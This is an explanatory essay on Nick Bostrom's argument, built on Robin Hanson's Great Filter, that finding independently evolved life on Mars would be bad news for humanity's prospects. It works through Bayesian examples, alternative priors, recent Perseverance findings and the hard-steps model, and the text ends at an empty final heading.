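# Bostrom's "Where Are They?": why finding alien life would be bad news

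## What the essay argues and where the argument came from

Nick Bostrom's *Where Are They?* is an essay about extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity, published in the May/June 2008 issue of MIT Technology Review. Bostrom is a philosopher who at the time directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. His title is a question that the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues over lunch in 1950. The universe contains an enormous number of stars, and civilizations have had billions of years to appear around them, yet humans have never seen a sign of an alien civilization. This absence of signs is called the Great Silence, and the puzzle it poses is called the Fermi paradox. Bostrom connects the puzzle with the search for microbes and fossils on Mars, which he hopes will find nothing.

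Bostrom writes that a completely sterile Mars would be good news. Traces of bacteria or algae would be bad news, even if the organisms had died out long ago. A trilobite or the skeleton of a small mammal would be very bad news, and the fossil of a vertebrate-like creature would be "by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover". He expects most readers of that newspaper would be thrilled.

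Bostrom does not number his steps, but the argument comes apart into six:

1. Humans have seen no sign of any extraterrestrial civilization. Nobody has visited, and nearly fifty years of listening with radio telescopes (as of 2008) had picked up no signal.
2. The number of places where a civilization could have started is vast. The galaxy has on the order of 100 billion stars and the observable universe on the order of 100 billion galaxies. Many of those stars have planets, and many of the planetary systems are much older than ours.
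3. So somewhere between a lifeless planet and a civilization visible across space there is a step, or a set of steps, so improbable that almost no planet gets through. This is the Great Filter.
4. The Great Filter lies either behind humanity (an early filter) or ahead of it (a late filter).
5. If life arose on Mars independently of life on Earth, then the origin of life is not very improbable, and it drops out as a candidate for an early filter. The more complex the Martian life, the more candidates drop out with it.
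6. An independent origin on Mars would therefore make a late filter more probable.

Step 3 depends on the two facts before it and on the assumption, which Bostrom defends at length, that some civilization that got far enough would spread and that we would notice. Step 5 applies only if life arose independently on Mars and Earth. Rocks travel between planets, and if one carried living cells from Mars to Earth or the other way, the two planets would share a single origin of life. We would then learn little from Martian microbes about how hard it is for life to arise from non-living matter (abiogenesis). Under step 6, a late filter becomes more likely than it was, but not necessarily likely.

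### The Great Filter

The name in step 3 comes from the economist Robin Hanson, whom Bostrom credits in a footnote. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, sets out a best guess at the path from dead matter to a civilization that colonizes most of the visible universe:

1. The right star system, including organic compounds
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single-cell life (prokaryotes)
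4. Complex single-cell life, including eukaryotes, whose cells have a nucleus
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Organisms made of many cells
7. Big-brained animals that use tools
8. Humanity's present stage
9. A colonization explosion

Hanson does not offer the list as complete. The Great Filter is the total difficulty of the path, which can come from one extremely hard step or several merely difficult ones. No colonization explosion seems to have reached us from any star in the visible universe, so Hanson calculates that the chance per star cannot be much above one in 10²². He then guesses that there are about nine hard biological steps, and adds two others, getting the right planet around the right star and humanity's own step from stage 8 to stage 9. These eleven steps could account for the silence if each let through one candidate in a hundred, since 100¹¹ is 10²². For a biological step, a one-in-a-hundred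 chance means an expected wait of about thirty billion years, a hundred times as long as he thinks a typical hard step took on Earth.

Hanson remarks that even if life evolved only once per galaxy, most of the filter's improbability would still be unexplained, because nobody has arrived from any of the other galaxies either.

Step 6 of the argument also depends on this total. The silence roughly fixes how improbable the whole path must be, so if an early stage turns out to be easy, the rest of the path must be less probable than we had assumed. Some of that added improbability may fall between stage 8 and stage 9. In Hanson's account, then, the easier we think the past stages were, the less optimistic we should be about our future.

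### Two tests for a step behind us

Bostrom proposes two signs that a past step could have been the filter, since nobody can rerun the history of life and count the failures. The step should have happened only once on Earth, and it should have taken a very long time after its prerequisites were in place. Flight, sight, photosynthesis and limbs lack the first sign because each evolved several times. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* is a weak candidate by the second, because it was quick by geological standards.

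Abiogenesis meets both criteria, though the evidence is thin. As far as anyone knows, it happened once. In Bostrom's account, the oldest confirmed microfossils are about 3.5 billion years old, and there are tentative signs of life from a few hundred million years earlier but none from before 3.8 billion years ago. This record is consistent with life taking several hundred million years to appear after the Earth formed, but it isn't evidence of such a wait, because very few rocks of that age survive. Bostrom allows that life could have started considerably earlier and left no trace, and Hanson puts the delay anywhere between zero and about half a billion years.

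Complex cells look like the stronger case. Prokaryotes had the planet to themselves for some 1.8 billion years before eukaryotes appeared, and eukaryotes, again as far as anyone knows, evolved only once. Bostrom calls this "an excellent possible Great Filter". (He names multi-cellular life and sexual reproduction as strong candidates too, without running either through the tests.)

The clause about prerequisites matters here. Hanson points out that eukaryotes need oxygen, and that the atmosphere could fill with oxygen only after the iron in the oceans had slowly oxidized. The earliest large complex-cell fossils date from about that time. So some of the 1.8 billion years may reflect slow chemistry rather than an improbable step. Bostrom already knew about this problem when he wrote *Existential Risks* (2002). He explains in a footnote that oxygen breathing took a very long time to evolve but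 was not a difficult step, because the process that supplied the oxygen was slow but virtually certain to finish. In 2008 he included this caveat in his second test, but he did not apply it to the 1.8 billion years.

Twelve years before the essay, Hanson had found a further problem with inferring how hard a step is from how long it took. He described it in a mailing-list message (Hanson 1996) and in *The Great Filter*, and gave a fuller example in the 1998 paper. In the example, you have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so you nearly always fail. In the rare hours when all five locks open, the first two take about as long as expected. The third takes 0.20 hours on average, and the ten-hour and hundred-hour locks each take 0.24 hours.

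This is because a lock far too hard for the time available is about equally likely to open at any moment in the hour. Its difficulty determines how rarely the whole sequence succeeds, but barely affects how the time divides among the hard locks when it does. Anyone asking the question on Earth is in a place where the sequence succeeded.

A long delay may indicate that a step is hard, but it can't show whether the step happens on one planet in ten or one in a trillion, and a Great Filter requires odds much closer to the second. A very short delay is better evidence, because hard steps seldom finish quickly, so the step was probably easy. Bostrom's second test is therefore more useful for ruling out candidates than for confirming them.

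### August 1996

The argument began as a reaction to the news from a NASA news conference on 7 August 1996 about ALH84001, a meteorite from Mars. NASA (1996), in *Meteorite Yields Evidence of Primitive Life on Early Mars*, listed organic molecules, mineral features characteristic of biological activity, and possible microscopic fossils of bacteria-like organisms more than 3.6 billion years old. David McKay of the Johnson Space Center told reporters that the team had "quite reasonable evidence of past life on Mars", according to a New York Times update that Khare (1996) forwarded the same evening. Scientists were soon divided over whether nonbiological processes had made the fossil-like shapes, as Bostrom (1997) noted in a later revision of *Predictions from Philosophy?*, and the claim of past life has never won general acceptance.

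Hanson was posting to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological progress. His first message, Hanson (1996), in *Mars life implications*, went out on 8 August and doesn't mention a filter. He thought it improbable that life had gone from nothing to complex single cells in the few hundred million years after Earth and Mars cooled, and he wondered whether it had evolved more slowly elsewhere and then travelled here. The next day he decided that he had not really explained his reasoning, and he wrote a short paper in a morning. In the abstract, which he posted as Hanson (1996), in *Re: Mars life implications*, he already made the central inference that because space looks dead, a great filter stands between dead matter and lasting, expanding life, and that the easier it was for life to reach our stage, the worse our chances are from here.

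Bostrom (1996), signing as Niklas, replied on 13 August in *Re: The great filter*. He asked what could block the conclusion "that our far future is probably doomed" if life developed independently on Earth and on Mars. He saw three possible answers: the filter might sit at a later stage in the evolution of high intelligence, higher life forms might go on prospering but never expand into the cosmos, or they might expand in ways we cannot see. He also raised the separate possibility that intelligent life almost always destroys itself, and thought it would be interesting to list the ways this could happen.

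In the message, Bostrom doubted that a filter between simple life and intelligence could be strong enough, once we knew that two planets in one solar system had each produced life. He thought it might be likelier that advanced beings stay at home, because virtual reality is so much richer than "cold and monotonous space". Less than three hours later, Hanson (1996) objected in a reply headed *The Great Filter* that even people absorbed in virtual reality will want more hardware to run it on, and that it probably takes only one dissenter to start the expansion. By 2008 Bostrom was making much the same point, using the image of a single match that starts a fire.

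Clark (1996), in *The Great Filter*, reproduced Hanson's list, which then had seven stages, and observed that bacteria on Mars would make the first two look easy, "not a good sign". *New Scientist*'s editorial *Lonely Little Earthlings* (1996) drew a less alarming conclusion from the same rock. It suggested that life may be easier to create than to bring to an advanced stage, in which case humans may be among the first civilizations, with "plenty of protoplasm, but nobody to talk to". The evidence supports this reading well, because Martian microbes would clear only the first few stages on Hanson's list, and any stage from complex cells to big brains could still be an early filter.

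### From the mailing list to the magazine

Bostrom worked out the Mars argument in full in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, which he wrote in April 1997 and revised until September 1998. He imagines the excitement at finding that life had developed independently on Mars, then objects, "But wait a minute!" He takes an estimate of 10¹⁰ habitable planets in the galaxy and 10²⁰ in the visible universe, and adds four assumptions. Primitive life has a significant chance of evolving into something like human civilization. Such a civilization will probably learn to build self-replicating space probes if it prospers for a few hundred more years. It will then be able to colonize space cheaply, and there is a significant chance that it will choose to. Finally, we would notice if a wave of colonization had crossed the Earth's path.

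If these assumptions hold and life arose independently on Mars, we should almost certainly have seen a colonization wave. We have not, so Bostrom puts the probability that at least one assumption is false above 0.99. This reasoning is more careful than the magazine essay's because it leaves open which assumption is false. If the first is false, the filter lies between microbes and humans, which is good news for us. If the second is false because the technology needed for the probes tends to destroy whoever invents it, we may face catastrophe.

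Bostrom made this argument in a few lines of the 2002 paper on existential risks, calling the discovery of independently evolved life "bad news" and the discovery of multicellular life "especially depressing". The familiar wording came five years later in a BBC Radio 3 talk, Bostrom's *In the Great Silence there is Great Hope* (2007). It was the last of three talks in a series on alien life broadcast that July, according to SFFaudio's *BBC Radio 3 talks about Life, But Not As We Know It* (2007). The talk includes the lifeless sands, the trilobite, the front page and the 1.8 billion years. It also uses the term "Great Filter", without Hanson's name, but does not yet set out the two tests as such.

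For the magazine, Bostrom added the tests, the footnote citing Hanson, some arithmetic on how fast probes could cross the galaxy, and a longer passage on possible catastrophes. A newspaper version, *The dread planet* (Bostrom, 2008), followed in the Boston Globe on 25 May 2008, the day NASA's Phoenix lander was due to touch down on Mars. In it, Bostrom went back to the wording of the radio talk and credited "the economist and polymath Robin Hanson" in the main text.

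The magazine version is more cautious than the radio and Globe versions, and it is the fairer one to hold Bostrom to. On the radio and in the Globe, he says that finding a vertebrate fossil would make the probability "overwhelming" that the bulk of the filter is ahead, and that a filter ahead means humanity "is doomed to fail ever to reach technological maturity". In the magazine, he calls the probability "very great", and the passage no longer includes the clause about doom.

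The filter, the list of stages, the trade-off between an easy past and a bright future, and the application to Mars are all Hanson's. He wrote in 1998 that if Martian life had probably evolved independently, then the step from dead matter to single cells must be pretty easy, unless the two planets shared some special environment, and optimism would have to rest on other past steps being hard. He also wrote that evidence of extraterrestrials is "likely bad (though valuable) news". Hanson traces the idea of looking for steps that happened only once to a 1986 book by John Barrow and Frank Tipler. Bostrom combined that idea with the long delay to make a pair of explicit tests, spelled out that finding more complex life would be worse news, so that a trilobite would be worse than an alga, and said outright that he hoped the probes would find no life. Hanson also used Bostrom's work, adding a point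 of his to the draft in August 1996 and thanking "Niklas Bostrom" in the acknowledgements.

Bostrom thinks a barren Mars would give "some grounds for hope" that all or most of the filter is in the past, but not that it would make humanity safe. He also allows for more than one filter. Intelligent life might be extremely unlikely to arise and also very unlikely to last long enough to colonize space, so we could be alone in the galaxy and still be in danger. "Behind or ahead" in step 4 is shorthand for how much of the improbability lies in our past and how much in our future.

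Bostrom hopes Mars never had life, but he does not want to cancel the missions there, since refusing to look would not change the facts. If Mars did have life, he writes, "we might as well find out about it", because the answer bears on the risks humanity faces. Hanson had gone a little further. Researchers who listen for alien signals usually justify the work by what aliens might teach us, but Hanson thought the prospect of hearing nothing was itself a reason to fund it.

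## How finding life would change the odds

Step 6 of Bostrom's argument is that finding life on Mars would make a late filter more probable, but he doesn't say by how much. That depends on what you believed before the discovery. An example with made-up numbers shows how this works.

Suppose the whole Great Filter sits in one of three places, each with a prior probability of 1/3: at abiogenesis (A), somewhere between simple life and humanity's present stage (B), or ahead of us (C). Under A, life almost never starts, so the chance of finding life on Mars is practically 0. Under B or C, life starts fairly easily, and we can set the chance of finding it on Mars at 0.1. To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply each prior by the chance of what we observed under that hypothesis, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

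| Where the filter is | Prior | Chance of finding life on Mars | After finding life | After finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: abiogenesis | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| B: between simple life and us | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| C: ahead of us | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Finding life raises C from 0.33 to 0.50, while finding none lowers it only to 0.32. This can seem unfair, as if every finding counts as bad news, because the silent sky is already worrying and Martian microbes would make it more so.

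But finding nothing is good news, and it is also much the likelier result. In the example, the chance of finding life is 1 in 15 and the chance of finding none is 14 in 15. The rise in C would be fourteen times as large as the fall, but it is also fourteen times less likely, so the expected change is zero:

1/15 × 0.500 + 14/15 × 0.321 = 0.333

The same is true whatever numbers you start with, and this is usually called conservation of expected evidence. If you could predict that a search would, on average, make you more pessimistic, you should already be more pessimistic.

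So Bostrom can consistently dread a discovery and take only slight comfort from a barren planet. In the example, the comfort amounts to about one percentage point. It would be larger if, assuming life starts easily, Mars was very likely to have developed it and we were very likely to find the traces. If the chance of both were 0.9 instead of 0.1, a barren Mars would cut C to 0.08. But 0.9 is hard to defend, because a handful of rovers have examined only a tiny part of a planet that dried out billions of years ago.

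The 0.1 makes no difference to what happens if we do find life, because it is the same under B and C and cancels. The new probability of a late filter is simply C/(1 − A), so the news is as bad as the prior on A was large. Someone who gave A 0.9 and split the rest equally would see C jump from 0.05 to 0.50. Someone who already thought life starts easily, with A at 0.1 and the others at 0.45 each, would go from 0.45 to 0.50. They end up in the same place because the discovery doesn't touch the ratio of B to C. (A person who thinks B is nine times as likely as C will end up at 0.10, whatever they thought about A.)

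A vertebrate fossil would remove most of B too. Suppose three quarters of B's probability belongs to the steps that lead up to vertebrates, and one quarter to the steps after them. The fossil would then leave 1/12 for B and 1/3 for C. C's share of the remaining probability would rise only to 0.80, because tool-using intelligence would still be a candidate for the filter. Hanson notes that many biologists expect a large filter before intelligence, and that tool use on the human scale has evolved only once. If you find these points persuasive, a vertebrate fossil on Mars should worry you less than it would worry Bostrom.

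### If Martian life is related to us

So far the example has ignored panspermia. Suppose there is a 0.05 chance that living cells crossed between Earth and Mars and survived. The chance of life on Mars is then 0.05 even under A. Under B or C it is 0.145, since Mars could have life through transfer or a separate origin. If we find life and can't tell where it came from, the probability of C rises to 0.145/(0.05 + 0.145 + 0.145), or about 0.43. If the chance of transfer is 0.5, the probability of C rises only to 0.34, and we learn almost nothing about the filter from the discovery.

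Much therefore depends on whether biologists could show that the life originated independently. Hanson's criterion is that it should differ enough from ours to imply that it probably evolved separately. If it spread from one planet to the other, he writes, "we don't know much more than we did before".

Living or well-preserved cells would offer the best test of whether Martian life began separately. All known organisms store their genes in DNA or RNA, translate them into proteins by nearly the same code, and build the proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids. Much of this looks like historical accident. A Martian microbe with the same code would almost certainly be a relative, and its gene sequences could place it on Earth's family tree. A different code, or right-handed amino acids, would be evidence of a separate start. DNA alone would be weaker evidence of kinship, since chemistry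 might favour DNA wherever life begins. Differences could also mislead if cells travelled between the planets before life on Earth had settled on its present code.

Ancient traces are harder to test, because genetic molecules decay. In *Fragmented deoxyribonucleic acid could be extractable from Mars's surface rocks*, Zorzano, Basapathi Raghavendra and colleagues consider Martian mudstones that are about 3.5 billion years old and have been exposed to radiation for some 78 million years. They think fragments could be recoverable. A fossil shape or a mineral stain could convince everyone that Mars once had life without revealing whether that life was related to ours.

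Hanson also considers a wider panspermia, in which life began before the solar system existed and drifted here. Early life would then have had perhaps ten billion years to get through its hard steps, which could make the past look harder and so the future brighter. But a rare origin of life could also have seeded many planets, each with its own chance at the next step, which would work against that conclusion. Microbes on Mars related to ours would fit this wider panspermia as well as they would fit the transfer of life between Mars and Earth on a rock knocked off one of them.

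### When finding life would be good news

The example also puts the whole filter at one stage. *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (Verendel and Häggström, 2015) spreads the difficulty over several stages. N is the number of planets that could support life, perhaps 10²². Such a planet develops simple life with probability r, that life leads to a civilization like ours with probability s, and that civilization becomes visible across the universe with probability q. The expected number of visible civilizations is Nrsq. We see none, which suggests that Nrsq is at most of order 1, and so that rsq is no more than about 10⁻²².

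Nobody knows r, s or q, so Verendel and Häggström start from a prior over all three and update it. The chance that N planets all fail to produce a visible civilization is (1 − rsq)^N. Finding simple life on one planet multiplies this by r, and finding a civilization at our level multiplies it by rs instead. Following Bostrom, they leave our own existence out of the data. They measure humanity's prospects by the expected value of q after the update.

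The answer depends on the prior, and they try three:

- **Independent uniform.** Each of r, s and q is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and knowing one tells you nothing about the others.
- **Independent log-uniform.** Each power of ten is equally likely, down to a cutoff at 10⁻¹⁰⁰ that they admit is somewhat arbitrary. They add this prior because the uniform one gives a probability of only 10⁻⁵⁰ to r being below 10⁻⁵⁰, and r could well be that small if life needs one long RNA molecule to assemble by chance.
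- **Perfectly correlated log-uniform.** The three numbers are always equal, so a universe is either friendly to complexity at every stage or hostile to it at every stage.

Verendel and Häggström present the results as curves. Setting N to 10²² in their model gives roughly these values for expected q:

| Prior | Silence alone | Silence and simple life | Silence and a civilization like ours |
|---|---|---|---|
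| Independent uniform | 0.04 | 0.02 | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Independent log-uniform | 0.0042 | 0.0035 | 7 × 10⁻²² |
| Perfectly correlated | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

Under both independent priors, finding life lowers expected q, as Hanson and Bostrom argued. The discovery makes a large r more likely, so s and q have to be smaller to keep rsq tiny. With the log-uniform prior, finding simple life lowers expected q only a little, because s could easily be small enough to explain the silence by itself. Finding a civilization like ours would leave only q to explain the silence, so expected q is much lower in the last column.

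With perfect correlation the effect reverses, because there is only one unknown number and evidence that r is larger is also evidence that q is larger. If r, s and q are equal and their product is below about 10⁻²², each must be below about 5 × 10⁻⁸. Finding life would raise humanity's expected chance a hundredfold, but only to about one in forty million. Anyone who held this prior would have had very little hope before the discovery, because of the silence alone.

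Verendel and Häggström find the correlated prior "a bit too extreme to make a very good choice", but they show in an appendix that the reversal still holds if they mix in a little of the uniform prior. It therefore doesn't require assuming that the three numbers are equal. They conclude that the alarming reading "has some appeal" but needs some condition on the prior, and that any result here is highly tentative.

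A milder correlation is plausible, but its effect depends on which numbers it connects. Chemistry that favors life might well make both microbes and complex cells more likely, which would link r and s. It is harder to see why it would help a technological species survive its own inventions. If r and s rise together and q stays independent, Martian microbes are worse news than the independent priors suggest, because they make the whole biological past look easier. The correlation could reverse Bostrom's conclusion only if it also included q.

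### Other discoveries

Finding more habitable planets would be mildly bad news, because the path from a habitable planet to a visible civilization would have to be harder to explain the same silence. When astronomers reported in 2012 that planets were more common than expected, Gizmodo's *Does a galaxy filled with habitable planets mean humanity is doomed?* asked Hanson and Bostrom about it. Hanson called it bad news, since reaching our stage must have been easier than we thought. Bostrom called it "only slightly bad news for us", because the main uncertainty is how often a suitable planet produces intelligent life. Bostrom's view fits the arithmetic better, since the filter has to cover about twenty-two factors of ten and doubling the number of planets adds less than a third of one.

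Finding life on a planet around another star would be worse news. It would have much the same effect as finding life that arose independently on Mars, but a shared ancestor with life on Earth would be less likely, because cells would have had to survive a journey between stars.

Finding a civilization at our own level would be very bad news, as the last column of the table suggests. Hanson says the same about detecting alien radio signals, and adds that a nearer source would be worse news because it would suggest that such civilizations are common. Finding the ruins of a civilization like ours would be worse still, because we would know that one had failed at the stage we are about to enter.

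Finding alien technology that was visible across space and had lasted for millions of years would be good news for our chances of getting through the filter, because it would show that some civilization had passed all of it. It would also end the Great Silence. How long the aliens have lasted therefore matters as well as how advanced they are. A radio message from a million-year-old society that had never left home would be mixed news, since it would show that survival is possible but not that expansion is.

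### What Perseverance has found

The best candidate so far for a trace of Martian life is a mudstone called Cheyava Falls, which NASA's Perseverance rover examined in an ancient river valley at the edge of Jezero Crater. *Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars* (Hurowitz, Tice and colleagues, 2025) describes organic carbon in the rock, along with dark nodules and "leopard spots" up to a millimetre across. The spots have rims rich in iron phosphate, probably the mineral vivianite, and some cores contain an iron sulfide, probably greigite. The minerals seem to have formed at low temperature after the mud settled, in reactions that passed electrons from the organic matter to iron and sulfur. On Earth, microbes that get energy from such reactions produce both minerals.

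Hurowitz and colleagues call their finding a "potential biosignature", meaning a feature that is consistent with biology but needs more data before anyone decides whether life produced it. Their null hypothesis is that its origin was non-biological, and they look for ways that could have happened. The iron could have a non-biological explanation, because many organic compounds can strip iron from minerals at 10 to 80 °C without life, and meteorites or ordinary chemistry could have supplied the organics. Nobody has yet tested whether the compounds in this rock would do this.

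The sulfide is harder to explain without microbes. Organic matter can turn sulfate into sulfide by itself, but only extremely slowly below about 150 to 200 °C, and the rock shows no clear sign of having been that hot. Volcanic gases could have supplied sulfide from elsewhere, but the rover had seen no evidence of a suitable source on its way there. These difficulties count against the null hypothesis but fall well short of ruling it out, because we know Mars's chemistry mostly from a few rovers and meteorites.

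A newer result published in *Science Advances* in June 2026 strengthens the case for organic matter on Mars more than the case for life. Eos' *Perseverance Spots Organic Matter on Mars* reports that the rover's laser instrument found large, complex carbon molecules in Cheyava Falls and in a second mudstone nearby. The researchers count hundreds of detections, according to *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?* (Gohd, 2026). On Earth such carbon sometimes surrounds microbial fossils, but hot water can also produce it in rock, and many meteorites contain it. Adrian Broz, one of the paper's authors, told Eos that it was unclear where or how the molecules originated.

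None of this evidence can show whether life on Mars began independently of life on Earth. The minerals could show that something there lived by reducing iron and sulfate, as many microbes on Earth do, but not what it descended from. Even firm proof of life in this rock would therefore give us the 0.43 from the example, not the 0.50. The present evidence is much weaker. If we suppose, again only for illustration, that it is three times as likely on a Mars that had life as on one that never did, C rises from 0.33 to 0.35.

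Better evidence would have to come from the core that Perseverance drilled from the rock, which the team named Sapphire Canyon. Hurowitz and colleagues and Broz say that laboratories on Earth need to study it, but NASA has no approved mission to fetch it. The last plan was estimated to cost about $11 billion and would have delivered the samples in 2040. In January 2026 Congress declined to support the existing programme, which left more than 30 samples with no planned way to reach Earth (Live Science, *NASA's Mars Sample Return is dead*). On 9 November, NASA announced a new study of how to retrieve them (David, 2026, *NASA's New Mars Sample Return Effort Detailed*). The study team starts work in January 2027 and is due to report the following winter.

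## Whether the silence and our own existence support the argument

The calculations so far were based on the silence, inferring that the path to visibility must be hard because nobody has become visible. That follows only if we would have noticed anyone who completed the path.

### Whether we would notice anyone

Bostrom expects an expanding civilization to send out von Neumann probes, which are robotic spacecraft that copy themselves. A probe lands on a planet, moon or asteroid, mines it for raw material, builds replicas and launches them towards other stars. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. At a tenth of the speed of light, probes could reach every planet in it within a couple of million years, including the time they spend building replicas. At a hundredth of the speed of light, they might need twenty million years. Some planets are billions of years older than Earth, so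 neither time is long enough to explain why no probes have arrived.

Bostrom's argument needs only one civilization to expand, even if most might prefer to stay at home. Nearly all resources are out in space, and a civilization that starts out content could change its mind after fifty thousand years, a delay too short to matter. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, extends this reasoning beyond our galaxy with a deliberately simple model. If waves of probes could start once the universe was 4.5 billion years old, and moved at a tenth of light speed, one starting point per million galaxies would have been enough to fill half the universe by now. If the probes moved at near light speed, one per billion galaxies would have been enough.

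A common objection is that the search has barely begun. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, point out that most people who look for alien signals aren't puzzled by finding none, because they have searched so little so far. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?*, reply that the last step in Hanson's chain is a colonization explosion, which we would easily have detected.

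This reply is right about civilizations that rebuild whatever they reach. Hanson expects colonists to surround stars with energy collectors, or take them apart, within a million years of arriving. We can tell without radio telescopes that nobody has rebuilt our solar system, because planets such as Jupiter are still intact. The reply doesn't cover civilizations that stay on a few planets and occasionally broadcast. The galaxy could hold many of those without our knowing, so the silence is good evidence only about expansion.

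Aliens might also be hiding, perhaps to watch us as we watch animals in a zoo. Bostrom admits he cannot rule this out and sets it aside. Hanson accepts that colonists might leave some regions wild to learn from them, but doubts they would leave most places alone. Each extra preserve would teach them less, groups that used more of their resources would outcompete the others, and somebody would have to keep poachers out of an enormous volume of space. Our galaxy also looks much like its neighbours, so the preserve would have to include them too.

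Kipping reviews several other explanations for the silence. Probes might hunt other probes, though simulations suggest that this would barely reduce their numbers. Many colonies might never found others, leaving gaps in the expansion, and Earth might be in one of them. This proposal seems best to me because it doesn't require every alien to make the same choice. It works less well for machines that can use almost any rock, and a local gap wouldn't explain why distant galaxies look natural.

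If one of these explanations is right, we can infer little from the silence about how hard the path is, and Martian microbes would be much less worrying. But if an older civilization stops every newcomer from spreading, the filter is still ahead of us, though with a different cause.

The speed of expansion also matters. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, models civilizations that appear at random and spread in all directions at a fraction v of light speed. Of those whose light has had time to reach us, a share v³ would have had time to reach us themselves. At a tenth of light speed, that share is one in a thousand, so we would see nearly all of them before they arrived. At nine tenths, it is 73%, and they would arrive soon after their light. Anyone observing the sky lives in a place that no such civilization has reached, so an empty sky is weaker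 evidence if expansion is fast.

### Why an empty sky may be unsurprising

Even if a complete search found no other civilizations, the result would puzzle only someone who had expected to find some. That expectation usually comes from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations by multiplying the rate of star formation by a series of factors, such as the fraction of habitable planets that develop life. People tend to enter a single best guess for each factor.

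Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, use a range of values for each factor instead. To see why this matters, suppose you give even odds to two theories, one on which life starts on a tenth of suitable planets and one on which it starts on one in 10³⁰. With 10²² planets, the average number that develop life is 5 × 10²⁰ because life is so common under the first theory, yet there is about a 50% chance that all of them are barren.

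Sandberg, Drexler and Ord estimate a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, using ranges meant to reflect current scientific uncertainty. Taking into account our failure to find anyone raises these figures to between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the universe, depending on how much the failed searches rule out.

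This limits how much the silence alone should frighten us. If silence had at least a 38% chance of occurring anyway, observing it can multiply the probability of any explanation by at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that some catastrophe destroys nearly every civilization should therefore raise that to no more than about 26%.

Bostrom's claim about Mars still holds, because much of the reassurance depends on the possibility that abiogenesis is very rare. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord allow its frequency to vary over more than 200 powers of ten, but let the chance that life leads to intelligence vary only between one in a thousand and one. If life on Mars showed that abiogenesis was easy, their remaining ranges would imply vast numbers of intelligent species in the observable universe, and something later would have to explain the silence. They conclude that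 the most restrictive factor is probably in our past, but that this no longer holds if our uncertainty about the past spans less than about seven powers of ten. An independent origin on Mars would remove most of their uncertainty.

However, one in a thousand is a generous minimum for the chance that complex cells, animals and human-level intelligence all evolve, and many biologists would put it much lower.

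### Whether the past steps were hard

The main theoretical reason for a lower estimate of how often intelligence evolves is the hard-steps model, which the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. Carter noticed that humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should have appeared earlier. It would be an odd coincidence if the usual time happened to match the life of a star, since biology and stellar physics are largely unrelated. Carter concluded that the usual time is far longer than the Sun's life, so on almost all planets the star dies before intelligence can evolve, and where intelligence does evolve, it tends to appear late.

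In Hanson's example of the five locks, the time left at the end of a successful hour averages 0.24 hours, the same as the average time spent on each of the two hardest locks. By the same reasoning, a planet should have about as much time left as one hard step took. Mills and colleagues estimate that Earth will stop being habitable in about a billion years, 5.6 billion years after it formed. At about a billion years per hard step, the 4.6 billion years since Earth formed correspond to between four and five steps.

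That agrees with the candidates Mills and colleagues list from earlier work: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. These are on average 0.84 billion years apart. The match gives the model only limited support, because the model predicts widely scattered intervals and many other histories would also have fitted it.

Mills and colleagues doubt that any of the five steps was intrinsically hard. Their objections apply to Bostrom's two tests, that a step happened only once and that it took a long time.

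A step may look unique because the other cases died out. Over a billion years ago, a cell took in a photosynthetic bacterium and became the ancestor of algae and plants. Biologists long treated this as a single event, until they recognized that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. It has only three known photosynthetic species, while land plants have more than 500,000. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have learned of them. A step may also happen only once because the first occurrence prevents another. Early life could have eaten or outcompeted any life that began later, and once it had filled the air with oxygen, the chemistry that first produced life could no longer take place in the open.

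The delays may have an environmental cause. People need at least half of today's oxygen level to live permanently, and the atmosphere did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago, 91% of the way through Earth's history to date. Complex cells needed far less, but the atmosphere probably lacked even that much until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra date the earliest fossil evidence of complex cells to about 1.78 billion years ago. Counted from when there was enough oxygen for these cells, Bostrom's 1.8-billion-year wait shrinks to roughly 0.4 to 0.6 billion years.

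Mills and colleagues say they have not disproved the hard-steps model, and I agree. Showing that a step could have been easy and still look unique doesn't show that it was easy. They propose testing their view by looking for oxygen-rich atmospheres, which should be common on Earth-like planets if they are right, and for technosignatures, which should be common on the older of those planets.

They also describe the Great Filter as depending on the hard-steps model, which is a mistake, because the filter is inferred from the silence. If the biological steps were easy, something else would have to explain the silence. Suitable planets might be rare, since Earth's mass, composition and orbit were settled at the start and other worlds may never build up enough oxygen. The improbable step might lie ahead of us. Or expanding civilizations might be common but hard to notice, in which case there is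 no filter to locate. Unless rare planets or undetected civilizations explain the silence, easy biology is bad news for the same reason that Martian life would be, because it makes a filter ahead of us more likely.

Others still think some of the steps were hard. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) identify the genetic code and symbolic language as two such steps. A code is useless without machinery to read it, and in living cells the code specifies that machinery, so the two had to develop together. The researchers argue that language posed a similar problem. Game theory supports their conjecture, but they don't estimate the odds. A Martian organism with its own genetic code would remove the code as an obstacle but leave language.

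### What our own existence adds

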